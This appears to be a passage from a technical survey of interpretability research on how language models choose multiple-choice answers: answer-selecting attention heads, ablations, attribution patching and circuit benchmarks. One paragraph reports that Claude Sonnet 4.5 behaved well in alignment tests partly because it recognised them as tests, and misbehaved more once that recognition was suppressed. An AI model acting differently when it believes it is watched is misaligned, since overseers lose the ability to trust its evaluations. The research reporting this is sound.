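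Rare training examples may therefore explain why a model fails to learn the format, but not which labels it can use once it has. The Greek names may work because the heads look for the Nth item of a familiar sequence, though the ordinary meanings of words like "desk" may also interfere with the choice.

The evidence about the four heads is correlational and rests on five sets of labels. Rosenthal and colleagues chose the heads because they attended decisively to some label, correct or not, and did not intervene on them. Sharper attention could cause the higher accuracy, or familiar labels could make the model more confident in its answer for some other reason, which then sharpens the attention.

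## Heads that select the answer in models up to 72 billion parameters

In *Listening to the Wise Few*, Tulchinskii, Kushnareva and colleagues (2024) looked for what they called select-and-copy heads in more than twenty open models, including versions of Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. At the final token, these attention heads attend to the end of the correct option and copy information from there. The 70-billion-parameter Llama models are the closest open counterparts of Chinchilla, because they also have 80 layers with 64 heads each.

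### A score for each option

The method turns a single head into a test-taker. For each option, it multiplies two vectors that the head computes anyway:

query-key score of an option = query at the final token · key at the option-end token

The option with the highest score counts as the head's answer. The rest of the network after that head plays no part.

This score is close, but not identical, to the one the model uses to set the head's attention. Llama and Qwen models represent word order by rotating every query and key by an angle that depends on the token's place in the prompt, so the dot product inside the model also depends on how far apart the two tokens are. Tulchinskii and colleagues used the vectors from before this rotation because they wanted heads that respond to an option's content, not its position.

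In Llama 2 7B, the best tokens for scoring an option were the newline that closes it and the full stop just before that newline. Averaging the score over all the words of the option worked poorly.

They also added two options to every question, "None of the above" and "I don't know", which are never correct. These help expose heads that only seem to select the correct answer. A head that always picks the last option is right 25% of the time when that option is D, but almost never when it is F. Heads that do well with four options usually do about as well with six.

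### Choosing one head out of thousands

Tulchinskii and colleagues set aside 500 of the 10,000 questions in each of four benchmarks. They measured every head's accuracy on those 500, then used the most accurate head alone to answer the other 9,500. One ordinary run of the model gives the scores of all its heads, so the 500 MMLU questions took about two minutes for Llama 3.1 8B.

Luck in selecting the head can't explain a good result on the other 9,500 questions. If all 5,120 heads of a 70-billion-parameter Llama merely guessed among the four real options, the luckiest would get roughly 32% of the 500 selection questions right, but only about 25% of the rest. However, the researchers use labelled answers to select the head, so it resembles a classifier found by search. Its accuracy shows that the match between query and key contains the answer, but not that the model relies on that head.

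The search repeatedly finds the same heads, which is some evidence that they have a stable role. In Llama 3.1 8B, four heads in layers 16 to 18 were more accurate than the model's own answers on all four benchmarks. They also ranked high on an artificial test that only requires finding the option that repeats a given word, much like the knowledge-free test for Chinchilla. When Tulchinskii and colleagues translated this test into Italian, French and Russian, seven of the ten best heads in Llama 2 7B were the same in all four languages. Heads found with the artificial test were less reliable on real questions. In Llama 3.1 8B they scored 61.7% on MMLU, against 63.4% for the head chosen on MMLU itself, but only 49.1% against 63.4% on HellaSwag, where the options are longer.

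A later version of the method needs no labelled answers. It ranks heads by how they attend:

head score = average total attention on the option-end tokens × share of questions on which the head's top option is not its favourite

A head's favourite is the option it picks most often. In an invented example, a head that puts 60% of its attention on the option ends and picks its favourite on 30% of the questions scores 0.6 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.42. A head that always picks the last option scores zero, however much attention it puts on the option ends.

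In Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the head with the top score on unlabelled real questions was also accurate on all four benchmarks. But some high-scoring heads had low accuracy. The formula gives higher scores to heads that vary their choice, so a head whose choice varies with something irrelevant, such as the length of the options, would also score well.

### One head against the whole model

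The four benchmarks are MMLU, HellaSwag, CosmosQA (questions about a short passage) and HaluDialogue (choosing the best reply in a conversation). Without worked examples in the prompt, the base Llama models and their best heads had these accuracies, in percent, with the model's own answer first and the single head second:

| Benchmark | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
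| MMLU | 60.3 / 61.0 | 75.3 / 74.5 | 59.1 / 62.5 | 72.9 / 75.9 |
| CosmosQA | 54.9 / 70.6 | 82.0 / 87.6 | 80.7 / 84.2 | 88.9 / 91.3 |
| HellaSwag | 33.5 / 60.9 | 82.5 / 82.1 | 39.2 / 64.0 | 69.5 / 85.2 |
| HaluDialogue | 46.6 / 52.3 | 44.3 / 67.8 | 51.5 / 56.1 | 18.9 / 68.7 |

The best head outperforms the full model in 14 of the 16 comparisons. Llama 3 70B narrowly outperforms its best head on MMLU and HellaSwag, and the same is true of its instruction-trained version. In most cases the heads are also somewhat less sensitive to the order of the options, though not in Llama 3 70B on MMLU. When Tulchinskii and colleagues shuffled the options and counted only questions answered correctly both before and after, that model scored 68.8% and its best head 66.0%.

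Tulchinskii and colleagues reported answer-selecting heads in every model they tested, including Qwen 2.5 72B. These heads generally outperformed the full model, but in Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the smallest Qwen tested, the best head sometimes did worse even without worked examples. This may be because training had already taught that model the multiple-choice format thoroughly.

### What the gap measures

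In the table, Llama 3.1 70B scores only 18.9% on HaluDialogue. The 8-billion-parameter model of the same generation scores 51.5%, so the larger model is unlikely to lack the knowledge. The correct answers are spread evenly over A to D, so a model that always answered A would score 25%. To score 18.9%, a model must either do worse than chance among the four real options or pick one of the two added options on at least about a quarter of the questions.

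The second explanation seems more likely. In HaluDialogue, the model has to choose the most suitable reply in a conversation, and one conversation ends with "Do you know who is in that movie?", to which "I don't know" is an ordinary reply. The model's own answer is marked wrong whenever it picks this option, while the search for the most accurate head filters out heads that pick it. Part of the 50-point gap may therefore come from the added options.

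A model's preference for certain labels explains another part of the gain. Tulchinskii and colleagues compared their heads with PriDe, a method that estimates this preference from 5% of the questions and corrects for it. In Llama 3.1 8B, PriDe raised HellaSwag accuracy from 38.8% to 63.0%, close to the best head's 63.4%. On MMLU it reached 62.4%, against the head's 63.4%. So most of the gain in this model comes from removing a bias, which doesn't require looking inside the network. PriDe is less dependable in other models. In Llama 2 7B, it lowered MMLU accuracy from 26.7% to 15.5%, while the best head reached 33.6%.

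The advantage also shrinks once a model learns the format. With five worked examples, Llama 3.1 8B got 63.7% on MMLU and its best head got 62.0%. When Tulchinskii and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on each benchmark, the model scored slightly higher than its best head on three of the four.

On four-option questions without worked examples, the older method of scoring each answer's text beat the query-key score on all four benchmarks, by a small margin on MMLU (38% against 35%) and a large one on HellaSwag (52% against 38%). The heads show a choice that the model fails to express as a letter, but scoring by text shows at least as much of it, so these results don't show that the heads contain more information than the model's output.

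*Think, Align, Select*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, tested how the gap changes when a model can reason in writing before it answers. Obozov, Tulchinskii and colleagues, in *Think, Align, Select*, used MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options:

| Model | Immediate answer | Best head, no reasoning | Answer after reasoning | Best head after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
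| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.8% | 33.4% | 36.8% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3 14B | 15.4% | 45.0% | 44.0% | 42.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 23.2% | 44.4% | 37.7% | 37.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 16.6% | 49.3% | 35.2% | 49.7% |

After reasoning for up to 3,000 tokens, the two Qwen3 models close the gap with their heads, but the other two models do not. Qwen3 14B got 44.0% after reasoning, while one of its heads got 45.0% without any. Developers train these models to reason before they answer, so their immediate answers are poor and make a weak benchmark for the heads.

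### Does the model overwrite a correct choice?

Tulchinskii and colleagues argued that the middle layers often find the right answer and that later layers revise it. A count of errors in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gives this some support. On MMLU, the best head was right and the model wrong on 7.99% of the questions. The model was right and the head wrong on 6.07%, so later layers, or other heads, fix about three-quarters as many errors as they introduce. The gap was wider on CosmosQA, at 8.64% against 2.64%. On HellaSwag the difference could be due to chance.

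In the same model, Tulchinskii and colleagues counted how many of the 28 heads in each layer ranked each option first. When the model answered correctly, up to 22 heads in a layer ranked the right option first about four fifths of the way through the network. When it answered wrongly, no option ranked first in more than about half the heads of any layer in the last third. They concluded that an error looks more like a failure of the heads to agree than a right choice that later layers replace. A single good head can still be right when the others disagree, since the researchers had picked it in advance for its accuracy.

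### Removing the heads

The evidence so far concerns what researchers can read from a head. To test whether the model needs these heads, Tulchinskii and colleagues took every head in Llama 3.1 8B whose query-key score gave the correct answer more often than chance and set all their outputs to zero at once. Accuracy dropped to near random, whereas removing the same number of randomly chosen heads reduced accuracy less.

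They repeated the test on the instruction-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B and on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Accuracy again fell a lot, but in some cases removing random heads lowered it about as much. They suggested that these models may also use other heads to decide, such as those involved in following instructions. They did not run the test on a model with 70 or 72 billion parameters, so the causal evidence only covers models up to about a tenth of Chinchilla's size.

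Even the clean result on Llama 3.1 8B has other possible explanations. Heads only had to beat chance to count as good, so the set may include many that do more than select answers. The good heads cluster in the middle layers, while the randomly chosen control heads come from the whole network, so removing the control heads would reduce accuracy less if middle-layer heads matter more for everything the model does. Zero is also an unnatural output for a head. A head may add the same vector on every prompt, which later layers depend on, and setting its output to zero removes that vector along with the information about the answer. The test measured only multiple-choice accuracy, so it can't show whether the model lost just its ability to choose or stopped working properly in general.

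Lieberum and colleagues replaced the activations of Chinchilla's output nodes with those from a question with a different answer. Doing the same for each head would avoid most of these problems, because the constant part of the head's output would stay in place. If the select-and-copy heads carry the choice, the model should then confidently give the other question's letter instead of guessing.

Using unrotated vectors matters less than the ablation's flaws. Tulchinskii and colleagues also ranked the options by the head's real attention weights. In Llama 3.1 8B, this gave 62.7% on MMLU, compared with 63.4% for the query-key score, and 84.2% on CosmosQA, compared with 84.0%. The gap was larger on HellaSwag, where the attention weights gave 59.5% and the query-key score 63.4%. In Llama 2 7B, the attention weights did better on two benchmarks and worse on the other two.

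But both measures compare the options only with one another. A head could put 97% of its attention on the first token of the prompt, 2% on the end of the right option and 1% on the rest. It would get a perfect score on both measures but copy hardly anything from the option. The label-free ranking avoids this by counting how much attention the options get in total.

### Are they content gatherers?

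Tulchinskii and colleagues described the label-reading heads in Chinchilla as a special case of select-and-copy heads. By where they attend, though, their own heads are closer to Chinchilla's content gatherers, which fetch the choice from the end of the right option, than to its correct letter heads, which read the label:

| | Select-and-copy heads | Content gatherers |
|---|---|---|
| How researchers found them | Accuracy of their ranking of the options | Their effect on the queries of correct letter heads |
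| Where they attend | The newline that closes the right option | The last token of the right answer text |
| Where they sit | Mostly layers 12–21 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B | Layers 19–26 of 80 |
| Known effect on later heads | Not traced | They direct the correct letter heads to a label |

The difference between the newline and the last word is probably minor, since a full stop before the newline worked about as well in Llama 2 7B. The difference in depth is larger. Chinchilla's gatherers are in the second quarter of the network, and Llama's best heads are around or after the middle. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B the best heads are later still, in layers 16 to 22 of 28. Since the models differ in training and architecture, the difference in depth alone doesn't rule out that the heads play the same role.

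Tulchinskii and colleagues also tried reading the answer from the label itself. In Llama 2 7B this was almost useless without worked examples, but some heads did well when the prompt contained five. They took the first result to be consistent with the Chinchilla study, which is puzzling because Chinchilla's correct letter heads read the labels in prompts without examples. A simpler explanation is that Llama 2 7B can't connect its choice to a letter in such prompts. It scored 26.7% on MMLU without examples and 43.8% with five, so heads that look up the right label may only work once the examples show the model what to do. If so, Llama would have both kinds of head, as Chinchilla does.

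Rosenthal and colleagues found four heads that attend to the option labels, in layers 14, 17, 20 and 24 of Qwen2.5-VL. Nobody has shown that these heads depend on heads that read the ends of the options.

The main missing evidence is a link from select-and-copy heads to later label-reading heads. Path patching from a select-and-copy head to the query of a label-reading head could supply it. The claim that select-and-copy heads copy also needs a test, because their attention pattern doesn't show whether they copy the answer text, the letter or the position in the list.

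### Moving a query in a 70-billion-parameter model

In a related study, *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) did run a causal test on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. They gave the model a list of things and asked it, for example, to find the fruit. Certain heads in the middle layers attended from the final token to the one fruit in the list.

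To check what the query contains, they copied it from the fruit prompt into a second prompt, where the task was to pick the vehicle from a different list that also contained a fruit. Like Tulchinskii and colleagues, they used the query before the rotation for word order. Moving a single head's query usually changed too little, because the other heads' queries still matched the vehicle. So they trained a mask to find a small set of heads whose queries, moved together, raised the fruit's score. Moving the queries of these heads made the model switch to the fruit in 86% of cases.

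The same heads worked for questions they had not been chosen on:

| What the question asks for | Share of cases in which the answer switched |
|---|---|
| Type of object | 86.3% |
| A person's profession | 83.6% |
| The country a landmark is in | 57.6% |
| A person's nationality | 50.4% |
| A word that rhymes | 4.1% |

The heads therefore select by meaning and hardly at all by sound. They also overlap strongly between tasks. Sen Sharma and colleagues used four selection tasks, including a multiple-choice version. When they found heads on one task and tested them on the others, the switch succeeded at least 70% of the time.

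The select-and-copy heads lack this kind of evidence, which comes from a model of Chinchilla's size. But the result holds for prompts in which the question follows the list. When the question came first, moving the queries had little effect. Sen Sharma and colleagues found that the model then relies more on checking each item against the question as it reads the item, and storing the result with it. At the end, the model only has to find an item marked as a match, so a query from another prompt contains nothing specific to that prompt's question.

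In the prompts that Tulchinskii and colleagues used, the question comes before the options, as in an exam. Much of their heads' accuracy may therefore come from the keys at the option ends, with a query that is nearly the same for every question. This would agree with what Sun and colleagues found for their decision heads. The query-key score can't confirm this, because it combines the two vectors into one number. Replacing each query with the average over many questions would help test it. If the head still ranked the options correctly, the model must have identified the correct option at the option positions, before the final token.

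## The labour of manual search and the move to automated methods

The researchers who traced Chinchilla's circuit did most of the work by hand. Nanda, who posted the results online but was neither a main contributor nor a main advisor, called the project a "many month manual slog" and a "massive infra pain". The team had written its first code for small models, and János Kramár had to redesign it extensively before it could handle large ones. DeepMind's language models also needed modifications before anyone could study them this way.

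Lieberum and colleagues concluded that the standard techniques work at 70 billion parameters but give results that are "relatively noisy and at times contradictory". They described finding and classifying components by hand as very labour-intensive, and wanted future work to automate as much of it as possible, provided the circuits stay faithful and complete.

Nanda came away "mildly more optimistic" about working on small models, which give much faster feedback.

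In the comments under Nanda's post, a reader asked whether the messy features would become cleaner if a model trained until its loss stopped falling. One commenter guessed that they would not, because a model can combine several signals. A member of the team added that a model has limited capacity even with unlimited training data, so it will probably still spread what it represents over many components.

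### Criticism and a change of aims

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an essay for the online magazine AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) listed the Chinchilla study among the field's disappointments. Dan Hendrycks had led the creation of MMLU, the source of the study's questions. He and Laura Hiscott doubted that anyone could understand large models this way, because the search had taken months of intensive effort. They also noted that the nodes performed worse when the task format changed "just slightly", and inferred that other parts of the model must be involved.

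The complaint about effort matches what the researchers wrote, but the complaint about format is less accurate. Only new labels hurt performance, not new separators or a missing introduction. The team also ran these tests on a compressed version of the attention of six heads, not on all 45 output nodes. The drop shows that the description of those six heads was incomplete, but not whether other components take over when the labels are unusual.

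Hendrycks and Hiscott also argued more generally that a large model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can grasp has to fit into roughly a paragraph. Compressing that much loses the rare cases, which is often where the risks are. For example, the seven-line program for the correct letter heads left out the length of the vectors and so could not predict what happens with unusual labels. But the argument is stronger against explaining a whole model than against explaining one behaviour, which may need far less detail. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommended putting fewer resources into the mechanistic approach and studying patterns of activity across many neurons instead.

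In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), the Stanford researcher Christopher Potts defended the field in general terms. He wrote that success stories were multiplying fast, but that people in the field were used to responses ranging from scepticism to dismissal.

By the end of 2025, DeepMind's interpretability team had shifted from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely to doing whatever work on models seemed most useful for safety. The team described the change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, and Nanda (2025) presented it in a talk on 1 December, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The team was disappointed by the progress of ambitious reverse-engineering, including its own. One obstacle it listed was self-repair, which keeps researchers from getting clean information out of causal interventions. Lieberum and colleagues had suspected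 self-repair when the total effects of Chinchilla's output nodes did not match their direct effects.

The team now wanted to judge methods by objective tasks with measurable results. Its main example came from Anthropic, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misbehaviour in alignment tests, partly because it recognised them as tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for this recognition from the model's activations, misbehaviour rose to about 8%. They had derived the direction from a single pair of prompts, with a very incomplete understanding of the model.

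The team had learned the same lesson from sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained networks that extract features from activations. The researchers had shown that nothing broke when they applied these networks to frontier models, but felt they had learned little about whether the features were useful. Nanda had said nearly the same about the Chinchilla work in 2023, and by the new standard that result was weak evidence of progress. The experiments with changed labels are better evidence, because the team accepts a falsifiable prediction as a test of understanding. The guess that the heads track the "Nth item in a list" made such a prediction, which partly failed.

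The team saw real partial progress and regarded ambitious reverse-engineering as one bet among several. Its view was less negative than that of Hendrycks and Hiscott, who called the returns from interpretability "roughly nonexistent". Readers objected from both sides. One comment under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* linked to Hendrycks and Hiscott's essay and called the outcome "entirely foreseeable". Another argued that demanding a payoff within ten years steers people away from important science.

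### Counting the runs

Exact activation patching needs a separate run of the model for each item patched. That is feasible for Chinchilla's 5,200 heads and MLP layers, at least on a few prompts. But a circuit also includes the connections between components, and there are far more of those.

In Chinchilla, each component can read the output of every component in earlier layers, and each MLP layer can also read the 64 heads in its own layer. With 80 layers there are 3,160 pairs of layers, so the count is:

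connections = 3,160 × 65 × 65 + 80 × 64 = 13,356,120

An attention head takes input through its query, key and value, and an earlier component may affect only one of them. Counting the three separately gives about 39.6 million connections. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) counted each MLP neuron at each token separately and got 2.7 billion in Chinchilla for a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

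Here is what that means for a single pair of prompts, if we assume one run per second:

| What the researcher patches | Runs | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers | 5,200 | 87 minutes |
| Connections between them | 13.4 million | 155 days |
| Connections, with query, key and value separate | 39.6 million | 459 days |
| Neurons at each of 1,024 tokens | 2.7 billion | 85 years |

Testing each of the 13.4 million connections on 128 pairs of prompts would take 1.7 billion runs. Researchers can run many prompts in parallel, and they can patch a whole layer first and look inside it only if it matters. But a layer may seem unimportant because one head in it helps the right answer as much as another hurts it.

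Lieberum and colleagues reduced the work by patching only the 45 components with the largest direct effects and tracing only the connections into the correct letter heads.

### Estimating every patch at once

Nanda proposed in *Attribution Patching* to replace the separate runs with an estimate. The idea came from an unfinished project at Anthropic. The estimate relies on the gradient, which measures how fast one number changes when another changes slightly. Attribution patching uses gradients with respect to a model's activations, rather than its parameters as in training.

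Take the door question again, with green at B in one prompt and at D in the other. The measure is the logit of D minus the logit of B. The method works as follows:

1. Run the model on the prompt with green at D and save every activation.
2. Run it on the prompt with green at B and save every activation.
3. Starting from the measure on the second prompt, work backwards through the network to get the gradient for every activation. This is one backward pass.
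4. For each component, multiply the difference between its two saved activations by its gradient and add up the products.

In symbols:

estimated effect = (activation on D prompt − activation on B prompt) · gradient on B prompt

Suppose a head's output has two numbers, (3, 1) on the D prompt and (1, 2) on the B prompt, and the measure's gradient with respect to that output is (0.5, −0.2). The difference between the outputs is (2, −1), so the estimate is 2 × 0.5 + (−1) × (−0.2) = 1.2. Copying this head's output from the D prompt should move the measure about 1.2 logits towards D.

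Step 4 involves only multiplication and addition, so the same three passes are enough for every component. A backward pass takes about as much computing as two forward runs, so each pair of prompts requires the equivalent of roughly four runs. For the 5,200 components and 128 pairs in Chinchilla, the total would be about 512 runs instead of 665,600. The saving grows with the number of items patched. Nanda estimated a 30,000-fold speed-up for patching every head at each of 100 tokens in GPT-2 XL.

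Scoring connections needs no extra passes either. The input to a component is a sum of earlier outputs, so a researcher can score a connection by multiplying the change in the earlier output by the gradient at the later component's input. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy) scored every connection this way and removed the least important ones. This found better circuits than the existing automated methods, which relied on actual patching.

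The estimate includes a component's influence through later components, which the direct effects that Lieberum and colleagues calculated leave out. It could therefore flag a head like head 18 in layer 24, whose direct effect is small, without a separate run. Nanda recommended using it to generate hypotheses, then patching the highest-scoring components exactly. This check removes components that scored too high, but it misses important components with low scores because nobody patches them.

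### Where the gradient misleads

The estimate assumes that the measure changes linearly with the activation. Nanda found this assumption reasonable for small activations, such as the output of one head, but poor for large ones, such as the whole residual stream. Kramár and colleagues, all four of whom had worked on the Chinchilla study, looked for important components that the estimate misses and found two common causes of these misses.

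The gradient estimate can fail when a head's attention is already close to its maximum. Suppose a head chooses between B and D, and B's score is 6 higher, so the softmax gives B 99.8% of the attention. Near that point, a small change in the score has almost no effect. If patching the query changes the gap from 6 to −2, B's attention falls to 12%, a drop of 88 percentage points, but the gradient at the starting point predicts a drop of only 2. Correct letter heads often put nearly all their attention on one label, so the estimate could miss the effects of patching their queries and keys.

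Kramár and colleagues fixed this by recomputing the softmax exactly with the patched query or key. They multiplied the resulting change in attention by the gradient with respect to the attention weights, and used the linear approximation only for the rest of the network. The correction takes less compute than two extra forward passes for all queries and keys together.

Integrated gradients are a more general fix. The researcher averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts instead of taking it at one end. In the example above, five evenly spaced points between 6 and −2 give an estimate of 89 percentage points, close to the true 88. Each point requires its own set of passes.

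The other cause is cancellation. A component may raise the correct logit directly while causing later layers to lower it, as McGrath and colleagues saw in the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla. Suppose the direct effect is 5.0 and the indirect effect is −4.5, for a total of 0.5. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, making it −4.95, the estimated total is 0.05, a tenth of the true value.

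To counter this, Kramár and colleagues recalculated the estimate once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averaged the absolute values of the results. In a ten-layer model where one layer carries the whole indirect effect, blocking that layer might give 5.0, blocking the component's own layer 0, and blocking each of the other eight 0.05. They divide the sum, 5.4, by nine instead of ten because the component's own layer contributes nothing, and get 0.6, close to the true 0.5. This takes one backward pass per layer, or 80 for Chinchilla, and about half that if the researcher reuses intermediate results. Cancellation depends heavily on the particular prompts, so the correction helps less when researchers average over many pairs.

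The corrected method can still miss effects, so Kramár and colleagues patched random groups of the remaining components and used the results to calculate, at a chosen level of confidence, how large a missed effect could be.

"AtP*: An efficient and scalable method for localizing LLM behaviour to components" reports tests of attribution patching on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Attribution patching found the most important components with less computation than any alternative tested, and the paper's corrections to the method improved it further. It was only somewhat less effective when the two prompts were unrelated pieces of text. The paper does not include tests on Chinchilla or comparisons with circuits that researchers had traced by hand.

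Kramár and colleagues judged their estimates against exact patching, so any flaw in exact patching carries over to their faster method. If later layers compensate for a patched head, its total effect is small, and a perfect estimate of that effect will be small too. A faster method would therefore not resolve the confusing results for Chinchilla's two strongest output nodes. It would, however, make it practical to look inside the 13 MLP layers among the output nodes, each of which Lieberum and colleagues had to treat as a single unit. Kramár and colleagues warned that single neurons may not be meaningful units either.

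### Scoring the circuits that automated methods find

An automated method ranks every connection, but a researcher still has to test whether the highest-ranked ones form a good circuit. Mueller and colleagues built one of the two tracks of their benchmark, MIB, to compare methods by the circuits their rankings produce. The tasks are the colour questions, an easier and a harder set of school science questions, arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits, and the recipient-naming task that Wang and colleagues had studied in GPT-2 small.

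For each method, they build circuits of increasing size, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. Everything outside the circuit gets its activations from a second prompt with, for example, the options in another order. They then measure the gap between the logits of the two prompts' correct answers and calculate

faithfulness = (gap with circuit − gap with nothing) / (gap with full model − gap with nothing)

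Suppose the full model favours the right answer by 5 logits. With an empty circuit, every component behaves as it does on the second prompt, and this gap is −3. A circuit with a gap of 3 recovers 6 of the 8 logits between −3 and 5, so its faithfulness is 0.75.

The main score, the circuit-model distance, is the area between the faithfulness curve and 1 over all circuit sizes, so zero is best. A faithfulness of 1.25 scores as badly as 0.75, because the aim is to reproduce the model, including the parts that work against the right answer. A second score, the performance ratio, is the area under the curve, so it is higher for circuits that favour the right answer more than the model does. The performance ratio suits the Chinchilla output nodes better, since Lieberum and colleagues chose them for their positive effects.

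These are the distances on multiple-choice questions. All the attribution methods here take their replacement activations from the second prompt:

| Method | Colours, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Colours, Gemma 2 2B | Colours, Llama 3.1 8B | Harder science, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuits | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Attribution patching of connections | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| The same with integrated gradients | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
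| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.69 |
| Exact patching of connections | 0.36 | not run | not run | not run |

The version with integrated gradients did best on average over all tasks, but not for Llama on multiple-choice questions. Llama's behaviour on these questions was also harder to reproduce than on other tasks. On the naming task and arithmetic, both methods that score connections came within 0.01 of Llama's behaviour.

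Mueller and colleagues could run exact patching on only one model for the multiple-choice task, and it did much worse there than the estimates. They suggested as a possible reason that the long running time had limited them to too few examples. They also noted that exact patching, like the estimates, tests each connection alone, so its results may not predict the effect of removing many connections at once.

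Methods that score whole components did badly partly because of how the benchmark measures size. Including a component counts as including all its outgoing connections, so these circuits can't be as small. The best component-level method did better on the performance ratio for the colour questions in Llama, scoring 1.87 against 1.05 for integrated gradients on connections. So the benchmark gives no reason to dismiss the Chinchilla nodes just for being whole components.

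A low distance also doesn't imply a small circuit. The score weights circuit sizes proportionally, so sizes between 50% and 100% of the model make up half of it. Random circuits score about 0.75, as would a method whose circuits reproduced nothing until they contained half of the model. A method whose circuits reproduced nothing at 5% of the connections and everything at 10% would score about 0.07, the level of the better results in the table. A score of 0.07 therefore gives little information about a circuit as small as Chinchilla's 45 output nodes, which are fewer than 1% of its components.

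Nobody knows the true circuit for any of these questions, so Mueller and colleagues also trained a small network to contain a known circuit for the naming task. They then measured how often each method ranked a true connection above a false one. Guessing would score 0.5. The best method scored 0.81, plain attribution patching 0.73, and exact patching 0.28.

Even a perfect ranking leaves out much of what took the Chinchilla team so long to work out, because it identifies the connections that matter but not the information they carry. MIB covers that information in a separate track, on finding variables such as the position of the correct answer in a model's activations.

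### The shared task

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on an open competition that used the same benchmark. Three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track.

One team combined existing methods by averaging the scores of three kinds of attribution patching, by using fast scores as the starting point for a slower method that learns which connections to keep, or by doing both. Doing both gave a distance of 0.04 on the colour questions in Qwen 2.5 0.5B, the best result in the competition, compared with 0.05 for the best earlier method.

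Another team improved the step from scores to circuit. It found that some connections help the right answer on some samples of questions and hurt it on others. It therefore resampled the questions many times, dropped connections whose effect kept changing sign, and reserved a fixed share of the circuit for the most helpful ones. This worked well on most tasks. On the colour questions in Llama 3.1 8B, it had a higher performance ratio than plain attribution patching but a worse distance, 0.45 compared with 0.09. The third team's method, which scored whole paths from input to output, did well on the naming task in GPT-2 but poorly in Qwen.

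Arad and colleagues found no clear winner because the ranking depends on which score is used. The colour task has only 110 questions for finding a circuit and 50 in the private test set, so a difference of 0.01 between methods means little. Many results are also missing. The team that combined methods submitted none for models with more than half a billion parameters, and Arad and colleagues did not compare running times, so we can't tell whether the gains would take too much compute on larger models.

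### Beyond 12 billion parameters

The largest model in MIB, Llama 3.1 8B, has about a ninth of Chinchilla's parameters, and Kramár and colleagues tested no model larger than 12 billion. Attribution patching needs the same number of passes at any size, so computing time alone should not rule it out at 70 billion. Its accuracy is harder to predict. Chinchilla has 80 layers and Pythia 12B has 36, so later layers have more chances to cancel the effects of earlier ones. But accuracy did not decline steadily with size in the MIB results. From Qwen to Gemma to Llama, the distance for plain attribution patching rose slightly on the colour questions (0.07, 0.08, 0.09) but fell on the naming task (0.15, 0.06, 0.01).

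Sen Sharma and colleagues automated part of a search in a 70-billion-parameter Llama by training a mask to pick the attention heads whose queries select an item from a list. The mask covers only attention heads and their queries, and it doesn't trace the connections before or after those heads.

Anthropic's attribution graphs use a different method, which works on its production models, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku. Researchers first train a second network to imitate the MLP layers using features. For a single prompt, they then hold the attention patterns and normalisation fixed and calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output. With those parts fixed, the contributions add up exactly, so treating them as linear causes no error within the graph. Finally, they remove the weak connections, then group similar features by hand.

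People can often recognise the units in a graph of this kind, such as a feature for a correct answer, whereas a circuit of heads and MLP layers has only units like "head 18 in layer 24". The graph also needs no second prompt, so it can show steps that both prompts of a pair would share, such as recognising that a letter should come next. The error now comes from the imitation network, which never fully matches the original. DeepMind's team wrote that the error of such feature-based methods "shows no signs of going away". Each graph also describes only one prompt, and researchers still have to read it.

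Fixing the attention patterns leaves out the most important step in answering a multiple-choice question, which is determining which tokens the content gatherers and correct letter heads attend to. A graph built with fixed patterns can show that a head copied the letter B but not why it attended to B. Kamath and colleagues developed their feature-pair method to explain this.

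## Testing whether models store the answer's position before its letter

The second track of MIB covers variables instead of connections. In it, Mueller and colleagues formed a precise hypothesis from a guess much like the "Nth item in a list" explanation of Chinchilla's correct letter heads.

### A hypothesis with two steps

The hypothesis is a small program, which researchers call a causal model:

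1. Work out the answer position, a number from 1 to 4.
2. Look up the label at that position in the prompt and output it.

Mueller and colleagues took the position variable from research on how models track which property belongs to which entity. Step 1 is a black box that returns the correct position for each prompt, so the hypothesis doesn't explain how the model chooses an answer.

A model could also skip the position and carry the letter itself from the answer text to the final token, as in the two-step mechanism that Lieberum and colleagues had expected to find. Both mechanisms give the same answer on an ordinary prompt, but they respond differently when researchers transplant information from another prompt. Here is an example:

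| | Base prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Question | A box is brown. What color is it? | The same |
| Options | A gray, B black, C white, D brown | M gray, N brown, O black, P white |
| Answer position | 4 | 2 |
| Label to output | D | N |

(MIB uses random letters such as E, Z, F and L. M to P are easier to follow.)

Without a transplant, the causal model outputs D on the base prompt. If we set the position to 2, step 2 looks up the second label in the base prompt and outputs B. If we set the label to N instead, the model outputs N, even though the base prompt has no option N. If a researcher can find the part of a network's activations that holds the position, transplanting it should make the network answer B.

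MIB uses three kinds of prompt pair, and only one of them separates all the possibilities:

| What differs in the second prompt | Its answer | Transplanting the position should give | Transplanting the label should give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position only | B | B | B |
| Letters only | P | D | P |
| Both | N | B | N |

In the first row, the position and the label lead to the same answer. In the second row, transplanting the position should change nothing, so a transplant with no effect also passes. If the three kinds count equally, such a transplant scores 33% for position.

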